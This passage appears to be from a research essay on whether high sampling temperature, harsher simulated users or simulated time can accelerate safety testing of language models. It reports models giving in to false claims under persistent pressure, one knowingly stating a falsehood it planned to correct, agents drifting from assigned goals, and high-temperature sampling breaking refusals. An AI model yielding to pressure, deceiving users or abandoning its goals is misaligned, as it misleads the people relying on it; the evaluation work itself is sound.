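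Coding agents show a collapse of this kind. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 50 real software bugs, with up to 500 steps and a context window of 262,000 tokens. At T = 1, the agent fixed 46% to 56% of the bugs, depending on the rule for discarding tokens. In a repeat of the experiment with the top-p rule, it fixed 2% at T = 1.5 and none at T = 2. In a related test on 100 bugs at T = 2, the agent's commands became garbled within a few turns under four of the rules.

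A safety test under those conditions would find very little deliberate-looking misbehaviour, because an agent that outputs nonsense can't carry out a plan. One sampling rule, top-nσ, keeps only tokens whose raw scores are close to the highest score. It avoided the collapse, and the agent fixed 56% of the bugs at T = 1.5 and 60% at T = 2. But it may also discard the one-in-a-million tokens that the tester raised the temperature to sample.

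A higher temperature can even shorten a failure. An agent stuck in a habit might have odds of one in a thousand of breaking out at each decision at T = 1, so the habit would last about 1,000 decisions. At T = 1.5 the odds become one in a hundred, and the habit lasts about 100 decisions. A test at the higher temperature would therefore make this failure look ten times shorter than it is at T = 1.

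### Heating tokens is different from heating whole outputs

If the formula applied to complete outputs as well as to single tokens, a failure with odds of one in a million against a normal output at T = 1 would have odds of one in ten thousand at T = 1.5, however many tokens it involved. A tester could then measure the odds at T = 1.5 and convert them back to the odds at T = 1.

For that to work, the sampler would have to raise the probability of each complete output to the power 1/T, then rescale the results once so that they add up to 100%. Ordinary temperature sampling rescales at every token instead. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the results differ, and *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. Ordinary sampling raises an output's original probability to the power 1/T, then divides it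 by a rescaling factor for each token. Those factors depend on the earlier tokens, so two outputs with the same original probability can end up with different probabilities.

Both papers study temperatures below 1, which researchers use to improve answers, but the algebra is the same above 1. If a model's first token starts a failure 10% of the time and a normal reply 90% of the time, the share of failures at T = 2 depends on how many equally likely continuations each has.

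| Ways to continue | Failure's share, heating each token | Failure's share, heating whole outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure 100, normal reply 1 | 25% | 77% |
| Failure 1, normal reply 100 | 25% | 3% |

Raising the temperature at each token gives 25% in both cases because it ignores later tokens. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) constructs a case in which the two methods produce almost entirely different outputs, even though each output is only two tokens long.

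Sampling from the whole-output version is hard because the choice of each token depends on what could follow every candidate. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that existing methods fail to sample from the target distribution with realistic amounts of compute.

A tester can still correct an ordinary high-temperature sample by weighting each output in proportion to its probability at the normal temperature divided by its probability at the higher one. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses weights of this kind to move from token-level sampling to the whole-output version. The correction works well for short replies but breaks down for long ones. In the toy model at T = 1.5, about 2.2 high-temperature outputs of 100 tokens carry as much information as one normal output. At 1,000 tokens, it takes about 3,100, because nearly all the high-temperature outputs contain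 slips and get almost no weight.

The method also requires the probability of every token, and the heated sampler must be able to produce every output that the normal one can. A long agent run makes the weighting worse because each action multiplies the weight by another ratio. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) shows how much these ratios can compound. Before training on multi-step tasks, a model gave about the same probability to the trained version's individual actions as to its own, but it was extremely unlikely to produce the trained version's successful runs from start to finish.

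### Temperature and refusals

Most measurements of how temperature affects safety use single replies to harmful requests. They can't show how raising the temperature affects a failure that builds up over a long run, but they test whether it makes even a simple failure more frequent in a predictable way.

Broadwater included temperature in Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, the repeated-sampling method described earlier. In a calibration stage, Broadwater ran a set of safety prompts many times on one small model, Gemma 3N E4B. GPT-4o mini labelled the replies, and any reply it didn't judge both safe and coherent counted as a failure. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). It rose to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0, about 1.4 times the rate at zero.

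The main stage tested four models on prompts from 18 categories of risk. The plan was to take 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. When Broadwater compared temperatures using equal numbers of samples, the failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B hardly changed, while GPT-OSS 20B's fell from about 8% at zero to about 3% at 0.8. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter paper on the same method, reports that failures in this stage rose with temperature, but it gives no figures and the equal-sample comparison doesn't support the claim.

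The labels help explain GPT-OSS's unexpected improvement. At temperature zero, 6.1% of its replies were gibberish, while only about 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse. The total fell by five points, so at least three of those points must have come from a drop in gibberish. Greedy decoding is prone to repetitive text, which a little randomness can break up, but Broadwater didn't test whether this explains the drop.

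The definition of failure also changes the comparison between models. At temperature zero, Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS when gibberish counted as a failure, and 11.4 times as often when it didn't. Under the strict labels, a reply to a request with harmful intent counted as a failure unless it explicitly refused, even if it contained only safe, general information.

Larsen (2026) separated unstable behaviour from unsafe behaviour in *The Instability of Safety*. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt five times at each of four temperatures from zero to 1.0, each time with a different random seed (the number that starts the random draw). A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

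Averaged over the models, the share of prompts whose five replies did not all receive the same label rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at T = 1. But compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that replies sampled at higher temperatures may be less coherent and so fail to address the request. Raising the temperature would therefore make the models look less safe to a tester who counted prompts with mixed labels, but safer to one who counted compliant replies.

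Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the judge did this for only 1 of 643 such prompts.

Larsen found the most instability in requests where the right answer is unclear. In a closer look at Llama, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The temperature formula may explain why moving from zero to 1 has a large effect on borderline decisions. If a token that begins a compliant reply has a 25% probability at T = 1, greedy decoding (T = 0) never picks it. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases its probability only to about 32%.

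Whether a test temperature adds stress depends on the temperature the product runs at. If a product runs at T = 1, a test at T = 1 adds no stress, and a test at temperature zero misses failures that users will see. Neither Broadwater nor Larsen went above 1.0, so for such a product their results show the effect of lowering the temperature more than the effect of raising it.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested higher temperatures in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They first recorded which of 2,650 prompts each of seven models refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each refused prompt at each of three temperatures. The table shows the share of these prompts for which at least one of the ten replies was coherent and didn't refuse.

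| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Increase from T = 1 to T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 4.9 times |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 2.1 times |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 1.9 times |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 1.9 times |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 2.0 times |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 1.5 times |

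Raising the temperature made lapses in refusal more common in every model, but the factor ranged from 1.5 to 4.9. It also changed the ranking. Llama had the fewest lapses at T = 1 and Gemma 4 12B had the fewest at T = 2, while Qwen2.5 went from the most to the third most. The test at T = 2 would therefore mislead a company choosing between these models for a product that runs at T = 1.

Llama's large increase may partly reflect its rule for discarding tokens, since the models weren't all sampled under the same conditions. Six models used their recommended settings, but Howard and colleagues gave Llama a different rule because its default made 70.5% of replies degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. The lapses also aren't all dangerous, because some of the prompts the models had refused were harmless.

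Refusals should be a favourable case for raising the temperature, because they depend on the first few words. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals began with the same four words. At T = 2, 43% of its replies to the prompts it had refused departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, although about half of those still used a recognised form of refusal. The experiment also stopped each reply at 128 tokens, which left little room for the errors that ruin long outputs. Even under these favourable conditions, no single acceleration factor fitted all the models.

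### Do errors become more random in long runs?

Raising the temperature would be more realistic if long runs naturally became more random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. It divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same mistake on every attempt, and variance, which is mistakes that differ between attempts. Both were larger on questions that made models reason for longer, and variance rose more steeply. On the hardest questions, variance also made up a larger share of total error for larger models than for smaller ones.

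This comparison is between different questions, so it doesn't follow a single run from start to finish. Questions that need more reasoning may simply be harder. Inconsistent results across attempts also don't mean that each attempt becomes more random as it goes on.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that results can also be inconsistent because two runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverge almost at once. The early difference affects later actions and the information they return. For one coding agent, the median point of divergence was the fifth token at temperature 1. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the median divergence to the 56th token but did not prevent it.

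An agent might therefore make a mistake by chance in its first sentence and then follow it with near certainty for the next 400 steps. Its errors would vary between runs, but its choices within each run would become more predictable, which fits the falling entropy that Luo and colleagues measured. A higher temperature adds randomness at every token, including late in the run, when such an agent's choices are least random. It would reproduce the spread of outcomes through a different process.

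### Taking more samples at the normal temperature

If ordinary runs already diverge within a few tokens, a tester can find rare failures by running the system many more times at its normal settings. These failures come from the same distribution that users will sample from, so the results need no conversion. In the shorter of the two papers, Broadwater calls Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing "distribution-preserving" because it keeps the prompts fixed. But fixed prompts preserve the output distribution only if the temperature also stays at its deployed value.

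The disadvantage is that rare failures take many samples to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a tester needs about 3/p samples, where p is the probability of failure per sample. A one-in-a-thousand failure takes about 3,000 samples, and a one-in-a-million failure takes about 3 million. If each failure depends on a single token, raising the temperature to 1.5 would cut those numbers to about 300 and 30,000.

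For short replies, the saving is often too small to justify the trouble. In Broadwater's example, sampling each of 225 prompts 50 times cost $0.95 per model, including the judge, compared with $0.06 for sampling each three times. At that price, 3,000 replies cost about 25 cents and 3 million cost about $250. Broadwater found that estimates for a prompt changed little after 20 to 50 samples, but that applies to failure rates of several per cent, and estimating a rate of one in a thousand would take far more samples.

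Larsen's results show that higher temperatures also require more samples per prompt to establish a model's usual response. For Llama, a single reply matched the most common label among five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. The extra samples therefore offset part of any saving from raising the temperature.

Agent runs cost much more. If a 1,000-step run costs $5, 3,000 runs cost $15,000 and 3 million cost a prohibitive $15 million. A tester can reduce the cost by restarting saved runs at the normal temperature, within the limits described earlier.

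A tester can also raise the temperature for a single choice. If the tester knows which token begins the harmful plan in the toy model, the software can sample that token at T = 1.5 and all the others at T = 1. The plan then succeeds in about one output in 275, ten times the normal rate, and the tester can divide by this known factor to recover the normal rate. This avoids damaging the rest of the output. But in a real run, the tester seldom knows in advance where the decisive choice will occur, and many of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had no such choice.

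Some commercial models no longer allow any of these adjustments. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* from 2025, users of Claude Opus 4.1 could set temperature or top-p, but not both. Anthropic removed both settings with Claude Opus 4.7. A support reply in the Cursor thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* confirms that the model no longer accepts a temperature setting on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service.

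A tester who gets an error at least knows that something is wrong. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says it ignores the temperature setting for Opus 4.7. Someone who ran the same test there at T = 1 and T = 1.5 would get two sets of results sampled at the same temperature, and could easily conclude that the model's safety doesn't depend on temperature.

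## Does harsher user pressure stand in for longer use?

A tester can also make the simulated user harder to deal with while keeping the sampling settings fixed. The user can reject every answer, plead, insult the model or repeat the same false claim for 25 turns. Testers hope that one short, difficult conversation will produce the same failures as months of ordinary ones.

The case for substituting harsher pressure for longer use is strongest when failures happen at rare, difficult moments. Suppose a real user seriously disputes an answer once every 200 turns. A conversation with 25 disputes then contains as many of those moments as 5,000 turns of ordinary use. If the model's reply depends only on the current dispute, the tester can measure failures per dispute and convert that rate to failures per ordinary turn. This is like running Escobar and Meeker's washing machine at 112 loads a week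 instead of 8.

But 25 disputes in a row may not have the same effect as 25 disputes spread over longer use, because each one arrives with all the earlier ones still in the context and no ordinary work in between. Some long-run failures also involve no dispute. A user who confides more each week and gradually stops checking the replies may never object to anything. Testing with a hostile simulated user measures how the model reacts to hostility, so it could easily miss that kind of slow mutual adjustment.

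### Ten strong pushes or a thousand weak ones

Suppose a user applies 10 units of pressure in total, as 10 strong pushes, 100 weaker ones or 1,000 that are barely noticeable. The table shows the results under three simple rules for how the model might respond.

| How the model responds | 10 pushes of 1 unit | 100 pushes of 0.1 | 1,000 pushes of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each push has a separate chance of causing failure, equal to a tenth of its strength | 65% of conversations fail | 63% fail | 63% fail |
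| Pressure builds up, but a tenth of it fades every turn, and the model fails at 5 units | Fails on turn 7 | Never fails | Never fails |
| The model refuses any push above 0.5 units, gives way to weaker ones, and fails once it has moved 5 units | Never fails | Fails on turn 50 | Fails on turn 500 |

Harsh pressure is a valid shortcut only under the rule in the top row, where ten harsh turns have the same effect as 1,000 mild ones. If pressure fades, the harsh test produces artifacts, failures that would never occur in mild use. If the model refuses strong pushes but gives in to weak ones, it passes the harsh test but fails in ordinary use. Real models may not follow any of these rules exactly, but the harsh test could be accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic depending on which rule comes closest.

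### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested recent models against a simulated user who is confidently wrong and never concedes. Each turn, the user must make a new argument in one sentence, choosing from 24 tactics that include appeals to popularity, flawed logic and emotional appeals. The conversation ends when the model gives in or after 25 turns. The model counts as giving in only if it states the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

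In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave in on turn 12. In its written reasoning, the model recognized that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

The table shows how often each commercial model had given in on 100 questions with a false factual premise and 100 that assumed a stereotype.

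| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 questions per model that the model got wrong before the user applied any pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the models tested, but it also played the user and judged the replies, so its own scores may be biased. A human checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 88.

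Tang and colleagues correctly conclude that tests of only a few turns underestimate how often models give in. But these totals can't fall as a conversation continues, because a model that has given in stays in the count, so a rising total doesn't show that resistance wears down. Showing that requires the hazard, which is the chance that a model gives in at a given turn if it hasn't already.

For Claude Sonnet 5, the hazard fell. After turn 5, it had not yet given in on 58 of the false facts, and it gave in on 20 of those (34%) by turn 10. After turn 20, 28 remained, and it gave in on only 2 of them (7%) by turn 25. The hazard may have fallen simply because the model gave in early on the questions where its position was weakest, leaving those where it was strongest.

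Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the opposite pattern early on. Leaving out the 6 questions it got wrong at the start, it gave in on 45 of 94 (48%) by turn 5, then on 42 of the remaining 49 (86%) by turn 10. The second stretch contains one more challenge than the first, which is too few to explain the jump. Differences between questions can't explain it either, since they make the average hazard fall. Something seems to have built up during the conversation, perhaps the model's own concessions or better arguments that the simulated user found by reading the replies.

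### How much faster is a harsher user?

Tang and colleagues also weakened the simulated user in several ways and tested each version on DeepSeek V4 Pro with the false facts.

| Simulated user | Gave in by turn 5 | Gave in by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 50% | 92% |
| A weaker model plays the user | 46% | 75% |
| Only four tactics | 33% | 81% |
| Fixed scripts | 20% | scripts end at turn 5 |

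These results allow a rough estimate of an acceleration factor. The user with four tactics reached 81% by turn 25, and the full version reached that level between turns 10 and 15, a factor of about 2. The user played by a weaker model was nearly as fast as the full version at turn 5, but it took 25 turns to reach 75%, while the full version took 10, a factor of about 2.5. So even with one target model and one set of questions, the factor depends on where in the conversation we measure it.

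The two weakened users also switched order. One had the higher rate at turn 5 (46% against 33%), but the other did at turn 25 (81% against 75%). With only 100 questions, the later difference could easily be chance. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that pressure lies on a single scale from gentle to harsh. The sampling temperature made almost no difference. DeepSeek gave in on 91% to 93% of questions by turn 25 across four settings.

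All these simulated users object on every turn, though few people would argue about traffic-light sensors for 25 turns. The factor of 2 compares these users only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much faster either one makes the model fail than a person who objects occasionally would.

The models' ranking was more stable. The four commercial models ranked in the same order at turn 5 and turn 25 for both kinds of question. If a company only wants to know which model best resists persistent argument, a short test may be enough. That test would not establish whether the same model would do best with a mild user over several months.

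A tester can also train the simulated user to find failures. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, rewarding a model for messages that made the target fail. With a few thousand queries, the trained users made the target contradict its own correct answer in an average of 45% of attempts and fail a test of its memory of the conversation in an average of 19%. Fixed test conversations found few failures or none.

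The measured failure rate can therefore be close to zero or nearly half, depending on how hard the tester searches. A trained user is excellent for finding weaknesses, but its success rate is weak evidence of how often a real user would encounter them. For a similar reason, OpenAI's difficult prompts were a poor basis for forecasts.

### Is a forceful user more effective than a gentle one?

Harsher user pressure does not necessarily stand in for longer use. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the model's position weakened on 44.3% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility, 21.6% for plain pushback and 20.0% for flawed logic. But the simulated user chose its own tactics. If it tended to use emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening, the 44.3% figure would overstate their effect. Assigning the tactics at random would remove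 that problem.

Pushback without a stated opinion can change fewer of a model's answers than a stated opinion does. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions. In all three, repeating a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more answers than stating it once. Pushback without an opinion changed the fewest answers in Mistral 7B (10.7%) and Gemma 2 9B (0.8%). In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed 38.6% of answers, slightly more than the 32.8% for an opinion stated once.

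The most effective kind of pressure can also change with repetition. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied five models that handle images as well as text. Claims of authority worked better than social pressure at first, but social pressure worked better when repeated. Repetition made two of the models yield less often. In the reasoning version of Grok 4.2, the share of cases where its reasoning gave way fell from 37.1% with a single turn to 10.9% over several turns.

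Testing Grok with a single turn of pressure would therefore overestimate the effect of a longer argument. A team comparing forms of pressure could also pick the wrong one if it tried each only once.

### Repeated rejection and the Gemma models

Some of the most dramatic effects of user pressure come from messages that aren't especially harsh. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models number puzzles with no valid solution, then rejected every answer with neutral messages such as "Still incorrect." A judge model scored the replies for language resembling frustration or despair, from 0 for none to 10 for a complete breakdown.

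The mean negative-emotion score of Gemma 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns. The judge gave a score of at least 5, which counted as high, in over 70% of Gemma 27B's eight-turn runs, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Some of Gemma's replies degenerated into capital letters, apologies and crying emojis, while GPT-5.2's stayed almost entirely technical.

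The difference matters for reliability, whether or not the words reflect any inner state, because a model that breaks down is no longer working on the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed coherent, but in one case it wrote that it would no longer respond to messages that called its answers wrong.

Several controls help explain the rise. When Soligo and colleagues replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", the mean score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7, so eight turns on an impossible puzzle weren't enough by themselves to raise it. When they kept the rejections but hid the model's own earlier replies, the mean rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. Putting the whole history, including the earlier replies, into a single user message brought it back up to 5.7.

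So rejection starts the process, and the model's own distressed replies amplify it, much like the self-imitation that some agents may show during long runs. The spacing of the rejections could therefore matter a great deal. A user who rejects one answer in twenty leaves mostly calm replies in the history, which might steady the model, but Soligo and colleagues didn't test this. They also used aggressive, disappointed and sarcastic rejections only in three-turn conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether harsher wording could replace the extra turns.

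### Why a general acceleration factor won't work

A general acceleration factor would let a tester measure the effect of pressure on one model and apply it to others. The Gemma results rule that out for this kind of failure. Eight turns of rejection produced high negative emotion in most of Gemma's runs but almost none of GPT-5.2's. A factor measured on Gemma would be meaningless for GPT-5.2, which fails too rarely for testers to measure a separate one.

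The factor can also change within one model. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, with the calm reply in each pair marked as better than the frustrated one. The average share of replies that scored at least 5 fell from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs all came from number puzzles, but replies to ordinary questions improved too. A developer could make a similar change between releases without announcing it, so a tester would have to measure the factor again for every version.

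The training prevented breakdowns better than it helped the model recover from them. Soligo and colleagues started the retrained model partway through paraphrased versions of extremely frustrated replies and let it continue. It still scored at least 5 for frustration in 38% of cases. A test that only rejected the model's answers would make the problem look nearly solved.

### Pressure and length, separately and together

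The original goal-drift study by Arike and colleagues came closer to separating pressure from length. In one experiment with the simulated stock portfolio, news stories and stakeholder emails pressured agents for 30 steps to move away from their assigned goal, either profit or low emissions. In another, the agents faced no outside pressure but had to return to their assigned goal after pursuing a temporary one. A third experiment combined the outside pressure with the temporary goal.

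Under pressure alone, the results depended heavily on the prompt. The drift score measures how much pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. When the prompt also told the agent to ignore the competing goal completely, drift almost disappeared.

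With that stronger prompt, a long period spent on the temporary goal generally caused more drift than 30 steps of pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal, and adding pressure made the drift worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift, even after 64 steps.

Arike and colleagues suggest that an agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating its earlier, correct actions, while an agent returning from a temporary goal has to stop repeating its recent ones. To test this, they replaced the agents' side of the history with nonsense, and drift grew with the amount of nonsense. The models most affected tended to be those that had drifted most in the main experiment, although most of these correlations weren't statistically significant.

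If that explanation is right, a longer run can make an agent either more or less resistant to pressure. Eighty steps might help it resist a hostile message if its work has been good, or make it yield if the work has been bad. A tester who applies the pressure at step 1 would measure neither effect.

The models in that study are old. The newer ones in *Inherited Goal Drift* resisted this kind of pressure when they ran the fund themselves, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably after 32 steps on a temporary goal. In these models, a longer history showed a weakness that pressure alone didn't.

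The form of the pressure also mattered. While designing their messages, Arike and colleagues noticed that an email explaining how a change of course would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand, though they give no measurements. *Inherited Goal Drift* tested an even blunter message, in which the user directly told the agent to pursue the opposite goal, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the original goal in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did, although neither had drifted during 30 steps of indirect pressure.

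Obeying a user's direct instruction isn't always a failure, so the two tests may measure different things. This is another reason not to assume that a stronger message adds more of the same stress.

### Sudden changes and accumulated ones

In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied what happens before a model abandons a correct answer. They used conversations in which nine models, mostly outdated now, faced up to eight challenges, including emotional appeals, rudeness and claims of expert opinion. At each turn, they measured how much the user's message differed in meaning from the previous one, and added up those differences over the conversation.

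A large change from one message to the next sharply raised the hazard of failure, while a large accumulated change went with a lower hazard. Li and colleagues take the lower hazard as a sign that models adapt. But a conversation can accumulate a lot of change only if the model hasn't yet failed, so conversations with high totals may be those where the model's answers were less likely to fail anyway. The measure also responds to changes of subject or style, which needn't be hostile.

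The statistical results give mixed support to the idea of an acceleration factor, which stretches or compresses the time to failure. Statistical models that assume each influence works this way made better predictions than those that assume it multiplies the hazard. But the best-calibrated version, by a small margin, let each influence's effect differ from one language model to another.

### Stress that changes the reason for failing

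A stressor can make failures happen sooner and also change what kind of failures they are. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows this in 84,540 runs of a test based on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. On each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or wait. If it waited through all 20, it got two. Taking the marshmallow early counted as failure, which happened in about one run in six.

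The stressors were descriptions of the agent, not arguments with it. Some prompts described it as a child, an adult or an elderly person, and some said it craved marshmallows. A child persona multiplied the odds of failing at a given step by 8.65 compared with an adult persona, and an elderly persona multiplied them by 5.60. Craving marshmallows multiplied them by about 4 compared with having no stated preference.

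The researchers plotted survival curves, which show the share of runs that haven't yet failed at each step. A curve falls steeply when many runs fail close together. For some models the curve stayed nearly flat. For others it fell most steeply at the start, and for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small it fell steeply again late in the run.

The agents also wrote down their reasoning, and another model sorted the reasons they gave for failing. In the first six steps, the agents cited impulse or craving in 42.6% of failures. In the last six, that share fell to 16.0%, while they weighed costs against benefits in 42.4% of failures and mentioned fatigue or boredom in 19.7%.

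The personas also changed the reasons agents gave for failing. Agents playing a child cited impulse in 53.8% of their failures and weighing costs and benefits in only 11.6%. For agents playing an elderly person, the figures were 18.7% and 63.8%. So the persona that raised the hazard most produced mainly the reasons typical of early failures. A tester who used it to bring on late failures sooner would get many failures, but they would probably resemble early ones.

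This evidence has limits. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice, and a model that writes about fatigue has probably learned how people write about waiting. If child personas fail mostly at the start, they may explain part of the difference between early and late reasons. The models are also small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

### Drift without hostility

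Some emotional conversations move a model away from its usual assistant persona, even though the user isn't pushing for anything. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this persona drift inside the models. The axis is a direction in a model's internal activity with the assistant persona towards one end, and drift is movement away from that end.

GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations with Qwen 3 32B on each of four subjects. Qwen stayed close to its usual persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted much further when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. Other models showed the same contrast. The simulated users weren't trying to break the models' safeguards.

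Internal drift isn't a failure in itself, because the replies may still be good, but it is a possible cause of failure that a hostile user would be unlikely to reproduce. Someone who describes a painful week and thanks the model for listening applies almost no pressure by the standards of the sycophancy tests. Making that user shout at the model would change the subject and tone that seem to cause the drift. A tester who wants more drift would do better to make the emotional conversations longer than to make them angrier.

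### A comparison that would decide the matter

None of these studies holds the total amount of disagreement fixed while varying how it is spread over a conversation. A tester could run that comparison with four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Ordinary requests | Objections | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | 10 strong | Back to back |
| Clustered | 90 | 10 strong | All at the end |
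| Spread | 90 | 10 strong | One every ten turns |
| Mild | 60 | 40 mild | Spread evenly |

The strong objections would have the same wording and order wherever they appear. Human raters would score the force of each objection beforehand, so that the 40 mild ones have about the same total score as the 10 strong ones. The outcome would be the share of conversations in which the model gives in by the last objection.

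If the short and clustered conversations have different failure rates, the ordinary work before an argument affects how well the model resists pressure. If clustered objections cause more failures than spread ones, the effect of pressure fades between objections. If the mild conversations fail most often, the model is giving in to mild pressure in cases where it would resist harsh pressure. Harsh pressure could stand in for longer use only if all four rates are similar and the transcripts show the same kind of failure.

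Telling a failure rate of 20% from one of 40% would take about 80 conversations of each kind, or 24,800 turns in total. The tester would also need a matching set of 100-turn conversations with no objections, to count the failures that happen without them. A drawback of fixed wording is that scripted objections were much less effective against DeepSeek than ones that responded to its replies. The tester could let the simulated user adapt and have raters score the objections afterwards, but then the totals would match only roughly.

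Even the conversations that spread the objections out would take place in one sitting, so they could show whether ten objections have the same effect over 10 turns as over 100, but not whether they have the same effect over ten weeks.

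## Can elapsed time be simulated?

A tester can simulate a ten-week gap between two objections without waiting, because a language model does nothing between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an active state, in which a model reads and writes, from a standby state, in which it computes nothing. A month on standby changes neither the model's weights nor the text in its context. The model can estimate the length of the gap only from its next input. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the elapsed time has to come from an outside clock.

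A model with fixed weights doesn't change while idle, but its circumstances can. The date moves on, prices and appointments change, the user has new experiences, and the company may update the stored memories or replace the model. "Simulated time" can mean three procedures, which change different parts of these circumstances.

| Procedure | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the timestamps | The date the model reads | Stored memories, outside facts and the user |
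| Running sessions back to back | The number of sessions and whatever the software stores after each one | Outside facts and the user, unless the tester scripts them |
| Advancing a simulated world | The date and simulated facts such as stock, prices and emails | Anything the designer didn't build |

### Changing only the date

Changing the timestamp can substitute exactly for waiting when a model has been idle. If nothing else has changed, the model receives the same input whether 30 days pass or a tester moves the clock forward by 30 days. The tester can then check whether the model accounts for the gap.

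Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with 1,864 conversations. In each, an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a related question. The agent could answer from the earlier result or call a tool to check again. Each conversation came in three versions with different gaps before the last question. A stock price needs checking again after a few minutes, but a published regulation may not for months.

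Human annotators chose the better action, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They averaged each model's score on cases where people wanted a new check with its score on cases where they didn't, so guessing would give 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often once they had timestamps, even in cases where people saw no need.

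The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models use the number of turns as a rough sign of how old the information is. An experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests that models judge time partly by length. They asked six models which of two replies had taken longer to generate, and gave timestamps that contradicted the replies' lengths. When the prompt also stated the token counts, the four models without built-in reasoning were right only 13% to 49% of the time, while the two reasoning models were right 94% and 99%.

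If a model estimates elapsed time partly from the length of the conversation, changing the date on a ten-turn conversation won't have the same effect as 200 turns spread over the same period. This weakness may not last, though. Cheng and colleagues greatly improved small open-weight models by training them further on part of the data, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stud-ies what happens when someone returns to an old conversation. In its synthetic Chinese-language episodes, a user books an appointment, such as a medical check-up. The saved notes explain how to prepare and include a plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow. Later, the user asks how to plan the evening. The history and the question stay the same, but a virtual clock shows a date before the appointment, 30 days after it or 120 days after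 it.

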